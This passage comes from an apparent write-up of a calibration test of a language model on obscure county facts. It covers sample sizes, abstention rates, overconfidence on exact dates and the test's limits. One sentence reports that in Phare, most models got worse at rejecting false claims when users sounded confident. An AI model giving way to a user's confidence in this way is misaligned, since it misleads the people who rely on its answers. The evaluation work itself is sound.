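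The model attempted too few questions in the last three strata to judge its calibration there. The gaps look like those in the other strata, but the model could be underconfident or badly overconfident. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against the usual formula for error bars when there are fewer than a few hundred results, so the intervals here use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples. The model declined 312 of the 323 questions about recent, little-recorded county facts, which is a more useful finding than the gap. At this rate of abstention, getting 323 attempts would take about 9,500 questions.

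The other measurements help explain the gaps. Suppose that for settled county facts with few sources, asking for only the year raises accuracy from 30% to 58% and confidence from 75% to 80%. The gap falls from 45 points to 22, so much of the overconfidence is about the exact day. Suppose also that when the question has no date, the model names the former holder for 61 of the 100 posts that changed hands, with 90% confidence. Those 61 errors are outdated answers rather than fabricated ones.

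### What the test leaves out

The strata are equal in size, but users' questions are not spread evenly among them, so an average over the whole table would not show how well calibrated an assistant is in everyday use. To measure that, a researcher would need to know what share of real questions falls into each stratum, and only the companies that run the assistants have the records to estimate it.

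Real users also leave out the state or the year, include false assumptions, and ask follow-up questions. Tone alone can matter. In Phare, 10 of the 17 models became significantly worse at rejecting false claims when the user sounded confident. Users also often want a page of explanation instead of a date, and a model may give a different fact in a long answer than in a short one. *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) examines this mismatch.

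Finally, the test can include only facts that someone can confirm. If the minutes of a meeting are lost and the people involved have died, nobody can check an answer about it, so the test can't measure calibration on the most obscure local questions.
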